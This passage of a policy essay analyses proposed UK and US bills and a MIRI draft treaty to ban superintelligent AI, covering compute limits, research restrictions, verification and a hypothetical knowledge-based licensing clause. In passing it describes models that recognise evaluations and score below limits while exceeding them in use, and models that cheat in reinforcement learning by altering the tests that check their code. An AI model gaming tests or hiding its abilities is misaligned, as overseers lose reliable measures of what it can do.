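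Supporters can reply that sectoral regulators mostly deal with AI products already in use, whereas the bill covers systems that might be dangerous before anyone sells them. Sobel also presents the ban as compatible with the benefits of ordinary AI. The draft could support him better, since it explicitly rejects intended benefits as a defence. A government worried about growth could reasonably point to the London security team.

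Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The duty on computing suppliers would be one of the easier parts of the draft to adopt separately, because it could help the government find dangerous projects without banning any research.

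### Other objections

Reason's main complaint is that the American bill would ban existing AI for what later systems might do. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned characteristics, so if the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

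There is evidence for the second claim. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue about whether this "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also bans systems that can "automate" research, and it doesn't specify how much they must automate.

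Supporters might answer that a pause is meant to do this, because if a system that can do AI research is the last safe point to stop, a law that waited for superintelligence would be too late. That answer is coherent, but it requires them to defend the bill as a ban on much of today's most advanced AI. A permanent prohibition on possessing any system with a listed trait also goes further than a pause, which would end once there were safety rules. The sponsors could resolve this by setting measurable thresholds or by letting the new department license systems it had found safe.

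A ban in one country might also push the work abroad. Under section 38 of the British draft, nobody commits an offence solely through activities wholly outside the UK. A company could train its models abroad, though it might still be liable if a substantial part of the organisational work took place in London. The US-person support rule, by contrast, applies to Americans wherever they live. ControlAI considers a national law only a first step, and its draft requires the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. Sanders and Casar would make the same goal official US policy.

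Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Cappelletti wrote that the American bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The existing bill uses that term once and does not define it, according to Reason, so Casar would need to define it. The British draft's test of whether a human approved each material stage would be a reasonable starting point if the approval had to be more than a formality.

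## The draft treaty that bans kinds of research

The British and American bills mostly restrict AI according to what a system can do. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would also ban research on certain subjects. A researcher could break its rules without knowing or suspecting that anyone would use the work to build a superintelligence.

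*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, meant as an example for governments to revise. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

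### Limits on training

Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft treaty bases its limits on the number of operations in a training run, but its main limit is 10^24, a hundredth of that rule's threshold.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
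| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless the treaty's regulator grants an exemption |
| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exception |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. The draft would let anyone keep that many chips without supervision, but larger clusters would have to be in facilities open to inspectors. The Shenzhen company's three-month run on 2,000 chips would be about six times the main limit.

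The developer's purpose would not matter, because under Article II unauthorised development that exceeds the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Nobody would have to prove that a company that only wanted a better translation model was pursuing superintelligence, and the article mentions no way to rebut the assumption.

### Controlled and prohibited research

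Article VIII restricts research in four areas:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed
- methods of training that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

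A regulator would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work, but their government would have to monitor it and give the regulator access. Nobody could do prohibited research, and member states could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it.

The treaty would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, unless the research advanced general cognitive abilities. The regulator could also allow training runs above the main limit for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

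The team's cheaper reinforcement-learning method would probably fall under the first of the four areas, because it also improves general-purpose models. The team might argue that halving a cost is not a "dramatic" reduction, since the draft gives no figure, but it could not use its commercial purpose or a plan to publish as a defense.

This makes the inspector's job easier than under a catch-all. The inspector could not tell from the team's code why the team had written it, but could probably tell that it was a new training method. Someone would still have to predict whether the method would significantly increase capabilities, because the first area covers only methods that would. The draft leaves that prediction to the regulator instead of the researcher.

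The draft treaty also leaves penalties to each country, as long as they are proportionate and deter violations. A country could therefore stop restricted research whether or not the researcher knew it was restricted, but imprison only people who knew. Each country would also need a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. Such a system would suit a case like Fouchier's, where the result surprised the scientists.

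The closest American precedent is in nuclear law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" unless the government decides the data is safe to publish. A private physicist can therefore create restricted information without having seen a government secret. Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" doctrine but note that its constitutionality is unresolved. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A treaty would not settle the constitutional question, since treaties cannot override the US Constitution.

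### Who draws the boundaries

Every member state would have a representative in the regulator's Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and answer questions from researchers who were unsure about a project. The British draft does not provide for such questions.

The regulator's director-general could extend the restrictions immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The extension would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either could veto an extension to protect a method that its own companies relied on. Other countries would have to accept research rules that two governments controlled.

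### Why the draft limits research as well as computing power

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on computing power would fail without them. They rely on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take, after 4.2 years,

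10^24 ÷ 3^4.2 ≈ 10^22.

Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling the regulator. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cut the permitted size of unmonitored clusters by two-thirds every year, and would eventually be supervising home computers. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

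The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and more recent progress may have been much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated an annual fall of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025, which would cut the 4.2 years to between 13 and 20 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, puts the annual fall at two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says it could be tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

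There is also evidence that limits on computing power alone would slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes depend on scale, so developers might get much less out of such discoveries if they could not train larger models.

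This weakens the case for restricting research from the first day, but probably not the case for restricting it eventually. Even if the number of operations needed fell by only half each year, the hundredfold gap between the draft's two main limits would close in less than seven years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, argues that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

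### Checking what researchers are doing

A government that stopped its own researchers would want to know that other governments had done the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, although five, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Some are familiar, such as whistleblower rewards, interviews and resident auditors. Others would need more development, such as AI systems that search a company's code for new training methods and report only possible violations, so inspectors wouldn't need to see trade secrets.

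Scher deliberately leaves open which research to ban. That limits what the list can show, because a ban on chip designs would be much easier to check than a ban on ideas for better training. Chip designers need specialised software and a factory, but someone working on a training idea may need only a few chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in the main stage of training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. It estimated the computing power behind the experiments in each original paper that gave enough detail. A limit of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the innovations. The draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many chips without supervision, so much of this research could continue out of inspectors' sight.

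Barnett's finding is limited because he counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or later tests at a larger scale. He also left out reinforcement learning and other later training, so the result is weak evidence about the team whose method needs less computing power. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations was roughly doubling each year, and on that trend the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Inspectors might therefore miss many small improvements but have a better chance of finding the work behind a major one.

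For small experiments, governments would have to monitor people more than chips. Scher thinks this may be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into such research to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

AI systems that do research make this plan less reliable. A copy of a model cannot be interviewed and will not resign in protest, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate their work. This automation has already begun, so a treaty signed now would have to address it from the start. Inspectors could monitor what people ask models to do, but only on chips they knew about. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and warns that governments could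 misuse some of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression.

### Strict liability at a threshold

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernández (2025) argues on legal grounds for precise limits. Hernández objects to proposals to ban any AI that "could lead to human extinction", because a court could be sure that a system met that definition only after the disaster.

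Hernández was answering a question in an earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, about whether vague definitions matter when courts use them all the time. She replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. She also expects companies to exploit vague wording, much as multinationals legally avoid most of a tax.

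Her solution is to define dangerous precursors precisely and impose strict liability on anyone who crosses the defined threshold. She compares them with quantities used in nuclear arms control, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI she suggests, only as examples, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. The British bill lists similar skills, but its main offences require intention or recklessness.

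The draft treaty also defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, but nobody would have to apply that definition to enforce the treaty's limits on training. Hernández is wary of such limits because she expects companies to find ways around them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capabilities too, but point out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

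A ban on certain abilities poses a serious problem for strict liability, because a company has no reliable way to know before training whether a model will have them. If a company trains a model and then finds in testing that it can copy itself to other computers, the company has already broken the ban, however careful it was. But it could have calculated the number of operations before training started. Strict liability is therefore much fairer for a limit on operations, even though the ability to self-replicate is closer to the actual danger.

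### What the export-law comparison supports

Hernández defends strict liability by writing that under US export law "supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent". This is broadly right for civil penalties, though a criminal conviction requires wilfulness. But the quoted rule is a list-based control, so an exporter can check the list before shipping.

A catch-all could not work without a knowledge requirement. The Ohio pump company would then have been liable even if the buyer had deceived it with forged plans, and the maker of almost any ordinary product would face the same risk.

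The comparison therefore supports strict liability for crossing a published limit, such as 10^24 operations, but not for unlisted research that later turns out to have helped a superintelligence project. To cover that research, a legislature would have to extend the list or require some degree of knowledge.

### Keeping the list up to date

A list of AI methods could be out of date within months, since researchers keep inventing new ones. The draft's best answer is to restrict training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to techniques on an approved list, so a new method would be off limits until the regulator had examined it. An outdated list would then delay useful work instead of letting dangerous work through.

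This would not help with smaller runs, which need no approval. For those, the regulator would depend on the broader research categories, which are flexible but give researchers less certainty. In the discussion of Hernández's post, one commenter suggested starting with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improved. That is sensible if the danger is as great as supporters of a ban believe, but it would hinder harmless research more in the early years.

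### Harmless research

The draft would predictably restrict some beneficial research. A chip that did the same work with half the electricity would be good for the climate, but the draft restricts research on such chips because efficient data centres are easier to hide. The exemption for particular applications would not cover a hospital team that improved a general-purpose language model to read patients' notes if the improvement also worked for everything else.

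The regulator could class such work as controlled and let the team continue under supervision. This would be a reasonable compromise for a hospital, and perhaps for the team with the more efficient training method. But if the regulator let every commercially useful improvement continue, the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model would keep falling. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do little damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

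### Designing around the limits

Companies can also comply with the wording of a limit while defeating its purpose, as Nvidia did when it designed chips just within the export rules. The draft makes this harder because it requires supervision of runs well below the prohibited level and treats computers that work together over a network as one cluster. Limits on capabilities may also fail because models, as Scher notes, are getting better at recognising tests. A model might score below the limit in an evaluation but exceed it in use.

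A precise list does not help if it names the wrong features. Commenters on Hernández's post discussed the former US ban on "assault weapons", which named particular models and features. Hernández thought this precision made the ban workable as law. A critic replied that many of the features were cosmetic and that more powerful hunting rifles remained legal.

Another commenter, who works in Tokyo, recommended the approach of Japan's tax authority, which leaves some rules vague and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. Hernández doubted that this would work in Europe without strict liability, and worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad. A researcher facing prison would also have a stronger claim to a clear rule than a company disputing its tax bill.

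Export law combines the two approaches by adding a catch-all for items that aren't on its control list. An AI law could similarly set a fixed limit for everyone and add a knowledge test to cover developers who stay within that limit but knowingly help a superintelligence project.

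## A catch-all clause tested on five AI research projects

The knowledge test could be a single sentence. The following illustration does not come from any bill or treaty, but it follows the pattern of the US weapons rules:

> Anyone who performs AI research, or supplies anything for it, must have a licence if they know, or the regulator has informed them, that someone will use the research or what they supply to develop superintelligence.

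"Know" would include being aware that something is highly probable, as it does in the EAR. "Develop" would cover any project that aims to build AI that surpasses humans on most cognitive tasks, even if the project fails, just as the nuclear rule covers failed research on a bomb. The clause has no exception for published research, though it may need one.

These five projects range from an ordinary commercial deal to work that never leaves one company:

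| Project | Supplier | Item | End user | What the supplier knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | A cloud provider | Computing power | An AI company | The customer says it is building superintelligence |
| Cheaper training | A company's training team | A more efficient reinforcement-learning method | The same company's coding-assistant and general-model teams | Both teams plan to use the method |
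| University paper | Three academics | A new optimiser | Anyone who reads the paper | AI companies read such papers and use the good ideas |
| Automated research | A company's research-tools team | AI agents that plan and run experiments | The same company's research division | The agents will work on the next general model |
| Safety research | A non-profit laboratory | A way to catch cheating during training, which also speeds training up | An AI company | The company will use it to train its next general model |

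### What companies have said about their aims

The clause depends on what a project is for, and several AI companies have been open about their aims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. The following month, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to ifeng's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), SSI's website gives a safe superintelligence as its only goal, and the company has no revenue and no plans to sell products soon.

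Export law already uses statements like these. One red flag on BIS's list is that a customer's website or marketing advertised an ability to make advanced chips before 7 October 2022. BIS announced its main controls on Chinese chipmaking that day, so the flag relies on what companies said before they had a reason to hide that ability. An AI regulator could treat statements from 2025 and 2026 the same way.

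However, the word "superintelligence" is weaker evidence than it looks. Zuckerberg described a personal assistant, perhaps in smart glasses, that would help people reach their goals and be better friends. That could be an ambitious consumer product that falls well short of the legal definition. The US government has since made the word even vaguer by replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, under an order of 29 September announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A company with a federal contract for "super intelligence" may therefore be supplying translation software. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

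Other companies avoid the word. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour complain that Anthropic uses euphemisms such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A regulator that looked only for the word would penalise the more candid companies, and companies would soon learn to avoid it.

An aim can also be conditional. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. A company that plans to build something once certain conditions are met is still working towards it, even if OpenAI's lawyers could cite this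 position as evidence that the company might stop. The clause would be nearly useless if a promise to be careful exempted a project.

### Chips for a declared superintelligence project

The cloud provider in the first project would need a licence even without an official notice. It has positive knowledge because its customer has told it what the computing power is for.

Some real deals come close to this example. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that SSI would use Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to "accelerate its research and development efforts toward building a safe, superintelligent AI", Data Center Dynamics reported. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested in SSI, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. After seeing SSI's confidential work, Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to a further investment, which Evertiq's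 *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) put at $5 billion. SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

These deals are lawful today. If the clause applied, neither supplier could plausibly deny knowing what SSI was trying to build. SSI's promise to make the system safe would not help the suppliers, because the clause has no exception for safe superintelligence.

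The answer is less clear when the customer uses another word. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes a London company that is renting Nvidia chips from Google Cloud to build "superlearners" through reinforcement learning. The name is a reason to ask what a superlearner should be able to do, but it does not amount to knowledge. An official notice would matter here because the provider would learn from it whether the regulator regarded the customer as a superintelligence developer.

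The clause is harder still to apply to customers with several businesses. OpenAI does superintelligence research, but it also needs chips to run ChatGPT. In October 2026 it planned to buy TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A supplier may know OpenAI's general aim without knowing which chips will run ChatGPT and which will train the next model. If knowing the general aim is enough to trigger the clause, the supplier needs a licence for nearly everything it sells to OpenAI. If the supplier must know what particular chips will be used for, OpenAI could order them all for ChatGPT and reassign some later. A regulator could address this with licence conditions, such as requiring the customer to keep research chips in separate data centres and record every large training run.

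### A training method with two uses

The training team has found a way to halve the cost of reinforcement learning. It knows that the coding-assistant team and the general-model team will both use it. Whether the training team needs a licence depends on what the next general model is for.

If the project plan describes that model as a step towards superintelligence, the team has knowledge. The team probably also has knowledge if the plan doesn't mention superintelligence but the chief executive has called it the company's main goal, since an engineer would struggle to claim not to know this. But if the company has only promised customers a better model, the team doesn't need a licence. Two teams could therefore do the same work with the same consequences, and only one would need a licence.

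A notice that named the general-model project would remove this difference, because the team would then need a licence even if its company had never mentioned superintelligence.

The Ohio pump maker can sell to a timber plant and refuse to sell to an enrichment plant, but the training team does its research once for both the coding assistant and the general model. Because the clause covers performing research, the team would need a licence to keep working on the method at all, even for the coding assistant. It could not argue that the assistant was its main purpose, because the clause depends on how people will use the work. The British bill's "adjunct to research" provision reaches a similar result. A better clause would let the team develop the method for the coding assistant and require a licence before the general-model team could have it. The company would then need to keep the code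 separate, which would be awkward when both teams share training software.

### A paper with twenty users

The academics have designed a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. They have no customer or contract, and they want to publish.

Ideas like theirs can matter a great deal. Leahy and Alfour cite AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may originally have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. They attribute the drop to better algorithms, but because the comparison is in dollars, it also reflects faster and cheaper chips.

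None of the academics knows of anyone who will use the optimiser to develop superintelligence. But the clause covers use by "someone", and that makes knowledge surprisingly easy to find. Suppose 20 developers could use the optimiser, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of using it for a superintelligence project. The chance that none of them does so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one does is therefore

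1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The academics could be 95 percent confident that each developer would not use the work for the prohibited purpose and still think there was a 64 percent chance that at least one would. If "high probability" means only "more likely than not", as the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2004, 64 percent would be enough for knowledge, although a defendant could argue that today's definition requires more.

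The chance that at least one developer used the optimiser for superintelligence depends heavily on the assumptions. With 60 developers instead of 20, it would be about 95 percent. AI companies also copy one another, so their choices are not independent. If all 20 would make the same choice, the chance would be only 5 percent. But the 5 percent assumed for each developer is far too low for a company that has announced it is building superintelligence. If one of the 20 had a 90 percent chance of using the optimiser that way, the combined chance would rise to about 96 percent.

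A clause that worked like this would restrict the most useful research the most, because academics who wrote an important paper could be almost certain that some superintelligence project would use it. Sellers of physical goods rarely face this problem because export law applies to each sale separately. A screw manufacturer may be sure that some of its screws will end up in a missile, but it needs a licence only for a shipment that it knows will be used in one.

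The legislature could similarly replace "someone" with "the person receiving it". The academics would then weigh a 5 percent chance for each developer who asked for their code, and they could send it to most of them. But publishing the optimiser on a website supplies it to everyone, including the company with the 90 percent chance. The clause would have to either leave publication out or treat it as supply to every likely reader, which brings back the original problem.

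An official notice would settle whether the academics had knowledge. It would also require them to get a licence before publishing, the kind of prior restraint the Ninth Circuit judges objected to in Bernstein's case.

### Agents that do the company's research

The research-tools team supplies AI agents that choose experiments, write the code, run it and decide what to try next. OpenAI and Meta have both linked such work to superintelligence. Altman called using AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves.

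A company with that goal would need a licence for its agents, because the research-tools team would know what they were for, but a company that only wanted to make its models cheaper would not need one. This project may be the most dangerous of the five, since the agents could find dozens of improvements in the time a human team takes to find one. But the clause covers it only if someone in the company knows where the improvements will be used.

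With agents, it is also unclear who that someone would be. Suppose an agent writes in its log one night that a new training method would greatly help a superintelligence project, and no employee reads the entry. As Export Law Blog noted, the EAR do not even settle whether a company knows everything its employees know. A court might find that the company had knowledge because it possessed the log, or that it had none because no person was aware of the entry. An AI law should settle this in advance. It could require companies to search their agents' logs for specified warning signs, and treat them as knowing any result that the search should have found.

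A notice would work well here if it named the research programme and required a licence before agents could run experiments on the general model without human approval.

### Safety research that speeds up training

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes gets a high score by cheating, for example by altering the test that checks its code. The non-profit laboratory has found a way to detect this early. The company can then discard those attempts, so the model becomes more honest and learns faster.

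If the company has announced that it is building superintelligence, the laboratory knows that its method will contribute to that and therefore needs a licence. This holds even if the laboratory only wants to make AI safer, because safety research is part of at least one company's plan for getting to superintelligence. Altman's essay proposed solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue what people really want) and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. According to Constantin, the limits on superintelligence in the principles that OpenAI published in November 2026 could loosen as safety methods improved. The laboratory's success could therefore allow the company to train a more capable model.

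Stopping the laboratory would usually still be a mistake, because the company's existing models also cheat and its customers would be better off if they did not. The regulator could not avoid this just by declining to send a notice, since the clause applies to anyone who already knows. It could grant a licence on the condition that the company used the detector to test finished models but not to train new ones. The detector would then make models safer without making training faster, though the company could not use it to correct cheating during training.

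Alternatively, the law could exempt safety research altogether. The US-person support rule in the eCFR allows no licence exceptions for help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, presumably because almost no such help is benign. An AI law has more reason to make exceptions. But many kinds of training research could pass as safety research, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and more useful. An exemption would need a narrower test, such as whether the work made a model safer without significantly improving its other abilities. The laboratory's detector might not meet that test.

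### Where research differs from trade

Three of the problems in these projects come from applying a rule about trade to research.

An export involves a transfer, so the exporter has an occasion to check the facts and the regulator has a transaction to inspect. The training team and the research-tools team never transfer anything outside their company. Export law partly covers this case, because BIS counts a change of end use as a transfer even if nothing moves. An AI law could likewise treat a decision to use a coding-assistant method in a general model as a change of end use. Someone would then have to record that decision, because otherwise it may involve only an engineer copying a file.

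Making a pump is also separate from its end use, but in AI research the prohibited use may be a later stage of the same work. The training team might test its method on a small model in March, a medium one in June and the company's largest in October, with the same people and almost the same code. The clause applies to the Ohio company only if it knows about the enrichment plant by the day it ships. The training team, however, might learn in July, with the medium-sized run half finished, that the October run is part of a superintelligence project. Under the clause, it would then have to stop and apply for a licence. If only the team's knowledge in March counted, the work could go ahead whatever the team learned later. Requiring a new check before each large increase in scale would be a reasonable compromise.

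The hardest problem is that nobody may know which step will produce superintelligence. Physicists can say roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs. AI researchers have no such figure, and progress often consists of many small gains. Suppose ten teams each cut the computing power needed for training by 20 percent. Together they reduce it to

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11,

or about a ninth of the original amount. Each team could truthfully say that its own contribution was small and that the project might have succeeded without it.

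The definition of "develop" solves part of this problem. If all ten teams knew they were working for a project that aimed at superintelligence, they would all need licences, whichever step turned out to matter. But the definition does not help if a company aims only at a better general model and produces a superintelligent one, because until then there would have been no prohibited use to know about. The clause can control deliberate attempts to develop superintelligence, but controlling accidental development would require a fixed limit on training runs or abilities.

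### Naming the end users

The legislature could add a list of named end users, similar to the Entity List. Anyone who supplied a listed project would then need a licence, whatever they thought the project was doing.

A list would work very well for the rented chips. If SSI were on it, Google Cloud would not have to interpret SSI's website. If Ineffable Intelligence were not on it, the provider could rent the company chips unless the provider learned something new. A list would also help the academics if they sent their code only to people who asked, since they would have to consider the named recipients instead of estimating what 20 developers might do.

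Listing would work less well inside a large company. If the regulator listed OpenAI as a whole, the training team would need a licence to improve a chatbot. If it listed one project, the company could split the project or move the work to a team with a different name. A foreign buyer can also hide behind an alias, but a company can reorganise quickly without deceiving anyone. The list would therefore have to identify the project by the model it was training and cover any team that contributed to that model.

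The regulator would also need to know which projects to list. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing "superintelligence" developers, which in the government's new terminology may just mean developers of advanced AI. Such a system could produce the register of companies and projects needed to make the list.

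### Notices and notifications

An official notice helps most when the supplier has doubts, as with the superlearners, or when a company never mentions superintelligence. It helps least with the university paper. In all five projects, the notice depends on the regulator knowing more than the supplier, which is unlikely when the work is done inside a company.

The US-person support rule shows that a notice can be public and describe a kind of activity, which would suit research. BIS used this rule to inform all US persons that certain help for advanced chip factories in China and other arms-embargoed countries needed a licence, because it "could involve" support for weapons. An AI regulator could issue a similar notice for, for example, automated experiments on models above a certain size. Companies could plan around a public notice more easily than around a private letter, but the public notice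 would turn part of the catch-all into a list.

The other idea is to limit who needs a licence. The chip-factory notice exempts clerical staff, as well as individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless a company from an arms-embargoed country owns a majority of their employer. An AI clause that used the words "no one" without such exemptions would require every engineer on the training team to decide whether to apply for a licence. The law could place that duty on the company and penalise individuals only if they misled the company or ignored its decision.

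A duty to notify, as in Europe, would give the regulator some of the information it lacks. It would suit the two in-house projects and the safety laboratory, where the supplier knows roughly what the next step is but not where it will lead. The training team could report in March that the general-model team wanted its method, and the regulator could compare this with reports from the other nine teams whose gains would go into the same model. The regulator might then foresee the ninefold reduction, which no single team could. A duty to notify before publishing would burden the academics less than a licence requirement. But it would still delay their paper if they had to wait for an answer, and the regulator would receive far more papers than it could read.

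### A safe harbour

The last repair would be a safe harbour for people who had done what the regulator could reasonably expect of them. BIS proposed one for exporters in 2004. An exporter would have had to carry out the usual checks, resolve any red flags, and tell BIS before shipping what the flags were and how they were resolved. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. If it did not, the exporter would have had to contact BIS and could not have treated silence as agreement. In Export Law Blog's example, BIS could have cleared an order for supercomputers from a bakery in Addis Ababa, and the exporter would not have been liable if the bakery then sent them to North Korea.

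An exporter would have lost this protection if it was actually aware that a prohibited use was more likely than not. This applied even if BIS had agreed that the red flags were resolved, because the exporter's report must have left something out. BIS withdrew the proposal in October 2006, citing public comments and a review of its existing rules, according to Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau October 18, 2006* (2006). There is therefore no record of how well it would have worked.

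Something similar would be valuable for the safety laboratory. It could describe its detector and the company's plans, wait up to 45 days, and then share the method without fear of criminal liability for a later use. Anyone who followed the terms of a licence should have the same protection. The limit in the 2004 proposal would need to change, though, because the laboratory should be protected even if it knows the company is pursuing superintelligence, provided it has told the regulator so.

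A safe harbour for published work would free the academics from the 64 percent problem. It should protect only publishing, so a company that used the optimiser in a superintelligence project would still need a licence, even if it had published the idea itself. This is fair to researchers, but it would not slow the spread of better methods. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, warns that within a few years better algorithms and chips could make superintelligence cheap enough to build that nobody could monitor the work. If he is right, a safe harbour that is acceptable now would become dangerous, so the legislature should make it expire unless renewed.

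### The advantage of not asking

Every version of the clause that depends on knowledge is open to the objection that it would reward teams for not asking questions. A training team that asks what the general model is for may find that it needs a licence, while a team that doesn't ask can carry on without one. The clause may also favour the more dangerous company.

The ban on self-blinding partly addresses this. If a company's project forms had always included a line for the intended use of the results, and a manager deleted it after the clause became law, the deletion would be evidence of knowledge. So would telling the training team to stay away from meetings about the general model. A company's public statements about its aims also limit what its teams can avoid learning, so nobody at SSI could claim to be unaware of the company's only goal.

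But the ban covers only avoiding information, and without a red flag people are free not to look for it. A company whose forms had never asked about intended use would have nothing to delete, so it would not violate the ban. Neither would a company that chose vague language from the start, as long as its internal documents were equally vague. Many researchers judge a method by how much it improves a standard test, and have no particular reason to ask how it might be used later.

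The law could close this gap with a duty to ask, which should depend on who holds it. Under its 2004 proposal, BIS would have expected a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment to make more thorough inquiries than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. An AI law could similarly require any company that trains large general-purpose models to record what each training project is for, who will use the results and at what scale, and to update the record when the plan changes. The academics might only have to answer honestly if the regulator asked. A company could still lie in its records, but several teams would have to tell the same lie, and any of their members could report it.
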